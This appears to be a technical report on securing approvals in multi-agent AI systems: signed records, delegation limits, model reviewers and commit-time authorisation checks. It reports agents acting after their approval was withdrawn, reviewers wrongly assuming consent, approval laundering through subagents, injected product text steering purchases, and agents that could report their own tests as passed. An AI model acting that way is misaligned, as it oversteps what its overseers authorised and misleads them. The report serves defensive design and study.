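A2A's signatures cover an agent's card but not its artifacts. The card lists the agent's address and how to authenticate, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Since version 1.0, the protocol has had exact rules for signing a card and checking the signature. Without this check, someone could copy a trusted agent's card, change only the address and receive the work meant for that agent.

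Ghumare explains that a valid signature proves the card is unchanged, but the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. Chen and colleagues found that A2A messages, like artifacts, have no integrity fields. An encrypted connection protects a message only while it travels between two agents, so the receiving agent can alter it before passing it on.

Developers can add their own protection. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts*, the documentation of one software project, describes a signed receipt for every message and a cryptographically chained log that makes later changes detectable. An operator can then prove that one agent called another with particular inputs. Chen and colleagues review other proposals that sign each delegation from one agent to the next, or each tool call. These record who passed on authority or which tool an agent used,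 but not the user's individual requirements.

### What AP2 signs

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets agents buy things for people, comes closer to a full approval record. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the *checkout*, a statement of what it will sell and on what terms. A *checkout mandate* then authorises that purchase, and a *payment mandate* authorises the payment. Both mandates refer to the checkout by its hash, so an agent can't use the approval for a different checkout. UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's signed terms, so the mandate's signature also covers the merchant's signature.

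If the user is present, they see the final checkout and approve it. Otherwise, they sign an *open* mandate with conditions, such as a maximum price, and the agent later signs a *closed* mandate for a particular purchase. The merchant and the payment companies use ordinary code to check that the purchase meets the conditions. Language models are not allowed to run the screen where the user gives consent. The merchant and its payment processor return receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute about what each party saw.

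The records company could copy this structure. The data owner and the operations lead could sign a mandate to delete records older than 24 months from one named database, with a maximum number of records and a deadline. The release agent would then sign the exact deletion, and the database would check all the signatures and every condition in the mandate.

AP2 doesn't specify how the shopping agent works out what the user wants. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* partly addresses this gap by requiring the agent to repeat its understanding of the task, and the user to confirm it, before the agent buys anything in the user's absence. This catches errors that the user notices, but not conditions that neither of them thought to include. Research that Chen and colleagues cite found that text in product descriptions could steer agents into validly signed purchases that users had not intended.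 AP2's specification also excludes delegating mandates from one shopping agent to another, so it doesn't yet cover a chain of agents.

### What each record proves

The table assumes that the signers have kept their private keys secure and that the recipient checks each signature.

| Record | Origin | Integrity | Order of steps | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash | No | Yes, against a trusted copy of the hash | No | No |
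| Signed work product | Which key signed it | Yes | No | Only if an approver signed it as an approval |
| Signed A2A agent card | Which key signed the card | The card only | No | No |
| PROV graph | As recorded | Only if someone signs the graph | As recorded | Only if the graph includes it |
| in-toto layout and links | Who signed for each step | Yes | Yes | Only if approval is one of the steps |
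| SLSA build provenance | What built the package, and from what | At higher levels | The build only | No |
| Signed requirement manifest | Which agent's key signed it | Yes, after extraction | No | No |
| AP2 mandates | The user's or agent's key | Yes | Links the checkout to its payment | Yes, for one purchase or within set conditions |

None of these records proves that anyone used sound judgement. If the lawyer approves the deletion after reading a summary that leaves out a court order forbidding it, every hash will still match and every signature will still be valid.

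## Deciding who may approve a promotion

The company has to decide whose signatures count before it can rely on them. Its table of categories names a person to approve each promotion, but agents can send requests much faster than people can read them, so the company also needs to determine which promotions software can approve.

| Approver | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Producing agent | Creating drafts | Likely to repeat its own mistakes when it checks its work |
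| Second model | Finding faults in large amounts of text and code | May share the producer's mistakes |
| Deterministic test | Questions with an exact answer, such as whether a backup restores | Covers only the conditions someone wrote down |
| Person | Choices about goals, law and acceptable risk | Limited time and attention |
| Combination | Promotions with serious effects | Costs more, and each checker may rely on the others |

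The choice of approver depends mainly on whether someone can undo the action, how much it affects, and how independent the approver is of the producer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design based on reversibility and impact, in which software blocks actions on a deny list, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. For the records company, testing a script on invented records is low-risk. Moving old records to cheaper storage is reversible but could affect thousands of customers, and deleting them is permanent once the backups expire.

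Who may approve an action also depends on whom it affects. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets a model approve actions in all his own coding work, but approves them himself when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him.

### The Clark–Wilson model

Businesses had rules about independent approval long before they had computers. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson turned these rules into a security model for commercial data, where fraud and error usually matter more than secrecy.

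| Part of the model | Meaning | In the records example |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data | Data that only certified procedures may change | Plans, commits, releases and approval records |
| Unconstrained data | Everything else, including whatever people type in | Research notes, drafts and agents' messages |
| Transformation procedure | A program that takes constrained data from one valid state to another | `approve_plan`, `approve_commit` and `approve_release` |
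| Verification procedure | A check that the constrained data are in a valid state | A nightly check that every release links to a commit, a plan and their approvals |

The system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data. One entry might let the data owner run `approve_plan` on plans about customer records. Nobody can edit a plan directly. A procedure that receives unconstrained data, such as a draft, must either turn it into valid constrained data or reject it. Every procedure also writes to a log that nobody can edit.

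The model also requires *separation of duty*, meaning no one can complete a sensitive piece of work alone. For example, one clerk prepares a payment voucher and another issues the cheque. A strict version permanently assigns each clerk to one of these tasks. A more flexible version lets clerks do both, but not for the same voucher. The flexible version suits agents because it lets a coding agent review other agents' scripts but not its own.

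*ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents read, applies this rule to publication. In its governed mode, the person who publishes a draft must not be its author. The server enforces the rule, so a faulty app can't skip it.

Agents with different names may still be controlled by the same party, however. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents that can approve one another's requests can get round the rule by sending work through each other. A planning agent could start a subagent, tell it to approve the plan and present the result as an independent review. The company should therefore not accept approval from the producer, any agent it started or any agent whose instructions it can change. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, has a related safeguard that lets an agent give permissions to the agents it starts but never to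 itself.

Under Clark and Wilson's rules, whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. A company whose agents write most of its code could easily break this rule by letting the coding agent both maintain and call `approve_release`. An engineer can test whether `approve_release` rejects a missing signature, but can't certify that a language model will always make a valid decision.

### Why delegation should only narrow authority

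Suppose the operations lead authorises the release agent to delete at most 40,000 old records from one database before Sunday, after a successful backup test. The release agent may split the work among subagents, but it shouldn't be able to give them more authority than it has. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, define this condition exactly. A grant of authority γ includes:

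- C, the effects it permits
- O, the obligations to meet first
- X, the limits on which sources may fill in details that the grant leaves open
- Δ, the conditions for its validity, such as a deadline.

A delegated grant γ′ is no broader than γ, written γ′ ≤ γ, if

C′ ⊆ C, O ⊆ O′, X ⊆ X′ and Δ′ ⇒ Δ.

An agent that delegates its authority can remove permitted effects or add conditions, but it cannot add effects or remove conditions. For example, an agent authorized to delete accounts from one database after a backup test could authorize a subagent to delete only closed accounts by Saturday, but could not let it use a second database or skip the test.

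Wei and Xiong prove that authority can't grow along a chain in which every step obeys this rule. The original grant γ₀ is no broader than itself. If γₖ ≤ γ₀ and the next grant satisfies γₖ₊₁ ≤ γₖ, then γₖ₊₁ ≤ γ₀, because subset and implication relations are transitive. By induction, this holds for a chain of any length. If software also checks every action against a verified grant, no agent in the chain can produce an effect outside C₀.

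The proof is short because it assumes most of the engineering is already done. The credential has to list the permitted effects, since "database access" is too vague to check. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act for a user, is a poor fit. Ibrahim and Li (2026) explain in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, and that a chain of agents would need several nested tokens.

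Narrowing each grant doesn't protect a shared limit either. Two subagents that may each delete 40,000 records could delete 80,000 between them. Wei and Xiong therefore require each agent to reserve its share from a common budget before acting. They haven't measured the model in a deployed system. The delegation experiments described earlier suggest a practical problem, since agents that could only narrow permissions often passed on too few for the task. A subagent that needs more should be able to ask the operations lead, who granted the original authority.

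Wei and Xiong also prove that, under similar assumptions, data can't widen authority. If a plan contains the sentence "The owner also approves deleting the backups", the release agent may try to delete them, but doing so is still outside C. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, gives a practical version of this rule: agents shouldn't treat output from earlier agents as proof of authorisation. Otherwise, an agent without permission to delete records can get them deleted by asking an agent that has it. To prevent this *confused deputy* problem, the report recommends checking current authority at every privileged action.

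Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a parent agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside a subagent, so the task looks fully authorised. The model that reviews actions in Claude Code therefore checks the task when the parent delegates it, while the parent's own choices can still be distinguished from the user's request.

### The argument that one model cannot vouch for another

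Suppose the planning agent calls a tool named `legal_check`, which prompts another language model to assess whether the deletion is lawful. The model outputs "Cleared", and the software stores this as a tool result, in the same form as the result of a database query.

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) use the term *semantic laundering* for cases where a weakly supported claim gains standing by passing through a trusted interface. They divide tools into three classes.

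| Class | What it does | Example | Can its result count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reports the state of the world | A query that counts old records | Yes |
| Computation | Derives a result from observations by fixed rules | A program that sorts the records by age | Yes |
| Generator | Produces new statements | A language model asked for a legal opinion | No |

Their argument has three premises about ordinary agent software:

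1. It treats agents' statements and tools' results as the same kind of thing.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the tool's class.
3. It gives each claim a status, such as safe to assert, and statements written by models can influence that status.

Now the planning agent outputs the claim that the deletion is lawful, and `legal_check` returns the same answer. The software records that answer as an observation and raises the claim's status, although neither model has had input from the lawyer or any new evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that software of this kind can't avoid circular justification, even with a better second model.

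The premises describe a real fault, and labelling each tool with its class would be an easy improvement. Observers also need care, because a query may read a field that an agent wrote.

But the conclusion goes too far. Romanchuk and Bondar treat two models as the same process because both generate statements, but by that standard a second lawyer's opinion could never support the first's. They also define support as new observations or validated rules of inference, which excludes a model's verdict by definition. A practical decision should depend on whether the model is more likely to accept a true claim than a false one.

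### How much a second model's verdict adds

Suppose 60% of the coding agent's scripts are correct, and a checker passes 80% of correct scripts and 20% of faulty ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a script is correct once it has passed is

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.86.

The checker has raised the probability from 60% to 86% without running the script or observing anything new. The 86% is right only if the checker passes 20% of the faults this coding agent makes, and a checker with the same blind spots as the agent will pass more.

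| Share of the producer's faulty scripts that the checker passes | Probability that a passed script is correct |
|---|---|
| 20% | 86% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 60% |

In the last row, the checker passes correct and faulty scripts equally often, so its verdict gives no information about whether a script is correct. Adding a second checker helps only if it sometimes disagrees with the first. An independent one would raise 86% to 96%, but one that always agreed with the first would leave it at 86%.

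Models share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, found that they accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even in a fresh context with the source hidden. Using a different model family makes errors less correlated, but models still share some of them, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026).

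Strong models' errors may overlap less when they judge agents' work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found an average overlap in errors of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Two independent checkers that are each wrong on 15% of items would share about 8% of their combined errors by chance. These figures support using a reviewer from another vendor, but the company should measure the benefit by giving that reviewer faulty scripts written by the company's own coding agent.

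### Evidence of correctness and authority to approve

Perfect accuracy wouldn't give a checker the authority to approve a release. The checker could confirm that a script deletes exactly the records older than 24 months, but the data owner decides whether the company should delete them. The owner may also approve a plan without being sure it will work, such as one with only a 60% chance of saving money. Romanchuk and Bondar's conclusion is therefore more convincing for permission than for evidence, since no number of models outputting "approved" counts as the owner's approval.

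The owner can, however, delegate some decisions to a model. For example, the owner could state in advance that scripts that only read data may become commits after a second model reviews them. The authority then comes from the owner's rule, and the model decides only whether a script meets it. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second agent handles approval requests. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because turning it on doesn't expand what Codex may do without approval.

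### Approval fatigue

People approve nearly all permission prompts. When Anthropic introduced automatic review, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are routine, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to a series of commands.

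Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the model that reviews actions blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The study probably understates the care people take with their own projects, since the testers had nothing to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked through them faster from the start.

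Unclear approval prompts contribute to weak user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage that agents had done to files, and weak user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

Approvers can catch more unsafe requests when they have better information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject agents' actions. With a plain prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. They approved 24.2% when the screen showed the user's original restriction and linked the action to the earlier steps behind it, and 32.5% when a plain log gave the same facts. The linked version raised the median decision time from 16.3 to 33.2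 seconds. The difference between the log and the linked version could be chance, so most of the gain may come from having the facts, however they are presented.

Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily reduce the load on approvers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 actions that then went beyond the user's request, 133 went ahead because the person approved them when asked.

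### Models as reviewers

Claude Code and Codex can now both use a model as the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

In Anthropic's early tests, its model reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond the user's request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the history of a shared repository. Model reviewers may therefore be better at judging danger than authority. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes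 to production systems themselves.

Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes how the software company has Codex and Claude Code review each code change separately. A third agent then decides whether to approve the change under the company's policy, which includes fixed rules. This agent uses the same OpenAI model as the Codex reviewer, so its decision isn't fully independent of the reviews.

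### A review-load example

Suppose the records company's agents make 600 approval requests a day, six of them unsafe. Sixty of the 600 could have serious effects, including three of the six unsafe ones. The table uses the volunteers' results from Hossain and colleagues for human review and Anthropic's early error rates for the model.

| Arrangement | Human time per day | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused |
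|---|---|---|---|
| Person reviews all, plain prompt | 2 h 43 min | 3.3 | 50 |
| Person reviews all, linked evidence | 5 h 32 min | 1.5 | 84 |
| Model reviews 540, person reviews 60 with linked evidence | 33 min | 1.2 | 10 |
| Same, but the model also screens the 60 | 32 min | 0.6 | 10 |

Requiring linked evidence for every request takes the reviewer most of a working day and leads to many needless refusals. Leaving the 540 minor requests to a model cuts the reviewer's work to about half an hour. The reviewer could then use some of the time saved to spend two minutes on each serious request instead of 33 seconds.

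The last row assumes that the model and the person make independent mistakes. Together they would then miss 0.17 × 0.242, or about 4%, of unsafe requests with serious effects. The true figure would be higher if reviewers were less careful because they knew a model had checked first. Half the requests in the volunteers' study were unsafe, compared with 1% here, so real reviewers would probably be less suspicious and approve more requests, both safe and unsafe.

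Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many reviews each person does at each level of risk. When requests exceed the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. They also suggest inserting known faults to measure how many the reviewers catch. The company could add a few faulty scripts each month, provided that approving one can't cause it to run.

### When the approver is absent

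An approver's absence should never count as approval. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends that an agent stop and save its state before an action that needs approval has any effect, then resume when a decision arrives. Developers can test this by simulating both an approval and a rejection. The approver should name a deputy beforehand, because an agent that can choose a substitute approver may keep asking until someone agrees.

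The table applies these rules to the records company. The last two rows cover a standing approval for a reversible task and the removal of a prohibition.

| Promotion | Approver | Checks beforehand | If the approver is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft to plan | Data owner | Lawyer's written clearance | The owner's named deputy decides; otherwise it stays a draft |
| Plan to commit, script that only reads data | Second model from another vendor, under the owner's standing rule | Tests on invented records | A human reviewer decides; otherwise the script stays on its branch |
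| Plan to commit, script that changes or deletes data | Human reviewer who did not write the script | Tests, then review by a second model | Another qualified reviewer decides; otherwise the script stays on its branch |
| Commit to release, permanent deletion | Operations lead | Code checks the approvals, record count and backup | The lead's named deputy decides; otherwise the agent saves its state and waits, even if it misses the planned time |
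| Commit to release, moving old log files | Data owner and operations lead, by standing approval | Code confirms that the disk is 95% full and the script is unchanged | No one needs to be present; if a check fails, the files stay where they are |
| Lifting the lawyer's ban on deleting disputed records | Company's lawyer | Written confirmation that the dispute is over | Another lawyer with the same authority decides; otherwise the ban stays |

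## Checking approval at the moment of action

Suppose the operations lead approves the deletion script on Monday and the release agent runs it on Saturday night. By then, someone may have edited the script, pointed it at another database, found a fault in the backup or withdrawn the approval. If the agent relies on the approval it read on Monday, it may act on a decision that no longer applies. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. To prevent it, software has to check the approval again at the commit point, where it can still refuse the action.

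An approval can also fail without any change, if it never covered what the agent runs.

### Seventeen faults in released products

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories (public notices of a fault and its fix) for Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In each, the product did something with lasting effects that went beyond what a person or policy had approved. Something changed after the approval in five of the cases, and nothing changed in the other twelve.

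| What the approval covered | What the product ran | Change in between |
|---|---|---|
| A command that runs a script | The same command, with new contents in the script | Yes |
| A working folder | The command in another folder, after a link changed | Yes |
| A queued action | The action, after the policy became stricter | Yes |
| A command shown on screen | The command with arguments that the screen had hidden | No |
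| A file transfer on one machine | A transfer on another machine | No |
| A plug-in at a fixed version | The newest code from a branch of the same name | No |

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they provide little evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. Each fix checks one fact, such as whether the script still matches the approved copy. That repairs the known fault but could leave similar faults unfixed. Two designs from 2026 are instead meant to list everything that software should check before an agent acts.

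### Guarded commits

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify the file, the policy or the sequence of steps that Alice approved. Their design stores each decision in an *approval ledger*, a record that software can add to but not edit. A separate program, the *commit adapter*, reads the ledger before it performs the action. For the deletion, the process would be:

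1. A transaction manager opens a record for the deletion. It fixes the version of the company's policy and the part of the ledger that later checks may use.
2. The operations lead sees a fixed set of evidence and approves, edits or rejects the release.
3. The system adds the decision to the ledger, with the evidence and a hash of the approved script.
4. The release agent asks the adapter to run the script. The adapter checks four conditions and blocks the deletion if any of them fails.

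| Condition | What the adapter checks | In the records example |
|---|---|---|
| Path | The steps the workflow took include the required kind of approval | The run included the approval for permanent deletion, not the one for moving log files |
| Policy and ledger | The decision used the policy and ledger state fixed at the start | The lead did not decide under last year's deletion policy |
| Work product | The hash matches the one in the decision | The script is the version the lead approved |
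| Reuse or automation | A reused or automatic decision meets extra rules | The lead made a new decision, so the extra rules don't apply |

As with provenance records, the software that runs the workflow, not the agent, records the path. If the reviewer edits the work product, the ledger stores hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.

None of the four conditions covers a lead who withdraws the approval after it enters the ledger. The adapter checks the decision against a policy and ledger state fixed at the start, which makes decisions easy to reconstruct later but could cause it to miss recent changes. A company that adopts this design should add a check for withdrawals.

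### Keeping the credential away from the agent

Before companies used agents, the person who approved a code change on GitHub often also held the login needed to merge it. Now an agent can hold that login while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can merge the change without the review. The email agent described earlier had the same weakness, because it could delete mail regardless of its instructions.

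Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require *credential confinement*, meaning that only the adapter holds the password or token for the action. They describe three ways to arrange this:

- The transaction manager gives the adapter a short-lived token for one action on one version of the work product.
- Network rules prevent the agent from reaching the database or website directly.
- A sandbox hides the credential and lets the agent do nothing except send a request to the adapter.

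According to the paper, coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials. An agent could therefore bypass the adapter, however good the adapter's checks were. The paper assumes that agents are confined so they can't do this, and leaves each company to enforce that confinement.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) uses the approval itself as the credential. In its design for companies that share data under machine-readable contracts, an agent can draft a policy but can't publish it. Publishing requires an approval that works once, expires quickly and contains the hash of the exact draft, so a draft that changes after approval can't be published.

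### Reusing earlier decisions

People would have fewer requests to read if the adapter could reuse past approvals. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow this only if the policy version is the same, the context matches after software removes irrelevant differences, and the earlier reviewer's authority is still current. For a code change, the repository, test results and edits must all match. The system then writes a new approval record that links to the original decision. The new record cannot be the basis for another reuse.

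A company can also write automation rules, such as one that merges documentation changes without review. Each rule must state which cases it covers, what the software checks, which faults those checks would miss, and how to undo the result. Past agreement with reviewers isn't enough to justify a rule.

The researchers replayed 271,035 past decisions to see how many reviews these methods would have avoided. The last column shows how often the human decision had been different in the cases where using both methods would have avoided a review.

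| Past decisions | Number | Avoided by reuse | Avoided by reuse and rules | Human decision differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Wikipedia translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% | About 38% |

Exact matching hardly helped with code, because two changes are rarely identical. In translation, one rule let short passages skip review if they passed simple checks. Humans had decided differently from the rule in about 63% of the extra cases it covered. The ledger showed that the added disagreements came from that rule.

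The replay shows that software can build such records from real work. It reproduced the stored hash in all 252,386 cases that had one. The replay doesn't show that guarded commits prevent harmful actions, because the researchers didn't compare the design with a working approval system. The public data also contained no proof that the reviewers had authority, and the test of the path check used 999 artificial plans.

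### The five claims in commit-time authorisation

Santos-Grueiro's *commit-time authorisation* focuses more on what is true when the action happens. It requires one complete, current justification for the exact action, consisting of up to five kinds of claim.

| Claim | What must be true | For the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact action | The operations lead has not withdrawn the release |
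| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The lawyer has not changed the clearance |
| Dependency | The required earlier steps are complete | The backup test has finished |
| Binding | The requested action matches the approved one | The script, settings and database are the same |
| Eligibility | The chosen route is still open | Nobody has cancelled this run |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and the company decides which other claims an action needs. Different systems may supply these claims. For example, the lawyer's system can supply the claim about the clearance, and the backup service can supply the one about the test. Each system signs its own claims, and the agent can pass on a claim's identifier but can't create or alter the claim.

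One complete justification is enough, even if another has lapsed. If the operations lead and the deputy had both approved the deletion and the lead then withdrew, the deputy's approval would still allow it. This works if the lead withdrew to hand over the work, but not if the lead had discovered a problem. The company could cover that case by adding a premise that nobody with authority has an open objection.

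### How two invalid approvals can look valid

A check can go wrong even if every claim it uses is genuine and current. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent wants to change a support ticket:

1. The ticket is at version 7, and someone gives approval 3 for a change to it.
2. The ticket moves to version 8, so approval 3 no longer matches its state.
3. Someone gives approval 4 for version 8, then withdraws it. Nobody withdraws approval 3.

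| | Approval is live | Approval matches the current version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |
| Parts of both combined | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 |

A badly written program checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of version 8. It finds both and makes the change, although no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro calls this *evidence pooling*.

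The error comes from the order of two logical steps. Let V(*J*, *s*) mean that justification *J* has a valid claim of kind *s*. The correct rule is

∃*J* ∀*s* V(*J*, *s*),

so a single justification must satisfy every requirement. The careless program checks

∀*s* ∃*J* V(*J*, *s*),

which lets a different justification satisfy each requirement.

Commit-time authorisation prevents pooling by requiring every claim to name the justification it belongs to. Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that, under this rule, any accepted justification contains an approval that is still in force and was given for the current version. The proof assumes that the systems signing the claims are honest and never reuse an identifier. Pooling has appeared only in cases built to test for it, but it could happen at the records company if the lead approved script A, then approved script B, and later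 withdrew the approval of B but forgot to withdraw the approval of A.

### Checking and acting in one step

If a program checks the approval and then starts the deletion, the lead could withdraw approval in between. Santos-Grueiro tested this in 300 runs with separate services for approvals and tickets. The table shows whether the change went through after someone withdrew the only approval.

| Defence | Withdrawn before the last check | Withdrawn just after it |
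|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Check the ticket's version | Yes | Yes |
| Check both services again | No | Yes |
| Reserve the approval for one exact action | No | No |

Checking the ticket's version didn't help because withdrawing an approval leaves the ticket unchanged. Checking both services again narrowed the gap without closing it.

When one database holds both the approvals and the customer records, it can check the approval and delete the records in a single *transaction*, a group of operations that all succeed or all fail. The transaction locks the approval first, so nobody can change it before the records are deleted. When the approvals are in a separate system, the approval service can issue a *reservation*, a permission that works once, for one exact action, and soon expires. The database marks the reservation as used in the same transaction that deletes the records.

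The drawback is that a reservation can outlive a withdrawal. If it lasts for time τ and each system's clock is accurate to within ε, the deletion can happen up to

τ + 2ε

after the approval service issues it. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, a withdrawal could come too late by up to 1.002 seconds.

Compared with a simpler program that made the same checks, Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on the first check and, on average, less than a millisecond longer on the whole process, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Because both programs made the same checks, the added time comes from CommitGate's particular design. Even 57 milliseconds would make no practical difference to a deletion planned for Saturday night.

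Refused work is a larger drawback. When sixteen workers tried to change the same target at once, only one succeeded, because its change produced a new version and the other fifteen approvals were for the old one. An edit to an irrelevant field can also void an approval tied to a whole record, so the company should list only the facts that affect the decision.

### What agents do when an approval changes

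The same paper tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. The agents' instructions allowed an action only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the approver withdrew permission or a relevant fact changed. In some runs the agent received no signal, in others a notice, and in others a tool for checking the current status. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task without authority.

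| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's cybersecurity filter refused some of its requests.

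The first column makes the models look worse than it should, because in 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the change by reading the data again, but the four models with full results each still acted without authority in 8 to 13 of those runs.

A status tool helps only if the agent uses it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. Notices worked much better, but they have to arrive before the agent sends the final action. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen had sent that action together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it.

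Ordinary measures of success can hide the problem. Santos-Grueiro added revocable permissions to three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. When the permission ended just before the change, every model except Qwen, which rarely finished these tasks, still made the change in all three, and the benchmark's scorer gave full marks.

### Tests with LangChain and OpenHands

LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, can pause for a person's approval before it runs a tool. In the version tested, it then runs the approved call without rereading the approval or the data. Santos-Grueiro altered the data or the approval during that pause in 23 runs, and LangChain still made all 28 pending changes. In matching runs with CommitGate's checks, the software refused all 28. A more careful model would not have helped, because the model had no turn between the alteration and the action.

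The agents also caused the problem without outside interference. After a person approved two changes for version 7, all five models sent both changes together. The first change produced version 8, so the approval for the second had lapsed, but LangChain applied it anyway.

In trials with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, agents fixed a bug, ran tests and published the result. In some runs, the approver withdrew permission to publish to production, the version that customers use, without telling the agents. Without a check on the approval, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet still published to production in all 12 of these runs, and their code passed its tests every time. With the check, they never published to production, but published to a separately approved staging area in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. When nobody withdrew the approval, the check allowed all 12 publications.

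There were no unauthorised publications, but this follows from the design, since the check and the scoring used the same rule. It is more informative that agents took a permitted route after a refusal instead of trying to get around the check. But their instructions had told them about the staging area, so agents without such an alternative might react differently.

### What GitHub provides now

Companies can already get some of these checks from GitHub. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a repository owner can require reviews before anyone merges a pull request into an important branch. GitHub records the edits that the reviewer approved. An optional setting cancels the approval if those edits change or if the common starting point of the two branches brings in new changes.

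GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announces fixes for two related gaps. An approval now counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it. GitHub also rejects a merge that someone prepares on their own computer if its contents differ from GitHub's version.

The default settings leave other gaps. Administrators can bypass the rules unless the owner applies the rules to them. A required test counts as passed even if GitHub skipped it. Any person or program with write access to the repository can report a test result, unless the owner specifies which app must report it. A coding agent with write access could therefore report that its own tests had passed.

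GitHub lets a company list up to six people or teams as reviewers for a deployment, any one of whom can approve it (*Deployments and environments*). The company can also stop people from approving deployments they started. The deployment job gets the passwords for the live system only after approval (*Review deployments*). This protects the passwords while the request is waiting, but if the job runs an agent, that agent may be able to read them afterwards.

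GitHub Agentic Workflows come closest to credential confinement. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that all steps of an ordinary automated job share the same access, so a faulty agent could read the job's passwords. In an agentic workflow, the agent has read-only access. It writes a request, such as "create this issue", to a file, and a separate job with write access carries out the request after the agent finishes.

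According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), that job first checks the request's format, the number of requests, the text and links, the target repository and references to other items. These checks limit what an agent can do, but they don't include a person's approval. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that some configurations publish content or merge pull requests automatically.

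The defaults for code are more cautious. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, new pull requests start as drafts, and the job blocks changes to sensitive files such as agents' instructions. If the target branch has changed in the meantime, the job tries to combine the agent's edits with the newer code. The result may differ from what the agent tested, which is a good reason to review it afterwards.

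The table compares the three features with the claims in commit-time authorisation.

| Claim | Protected branch | Deployment environment | Agentic workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
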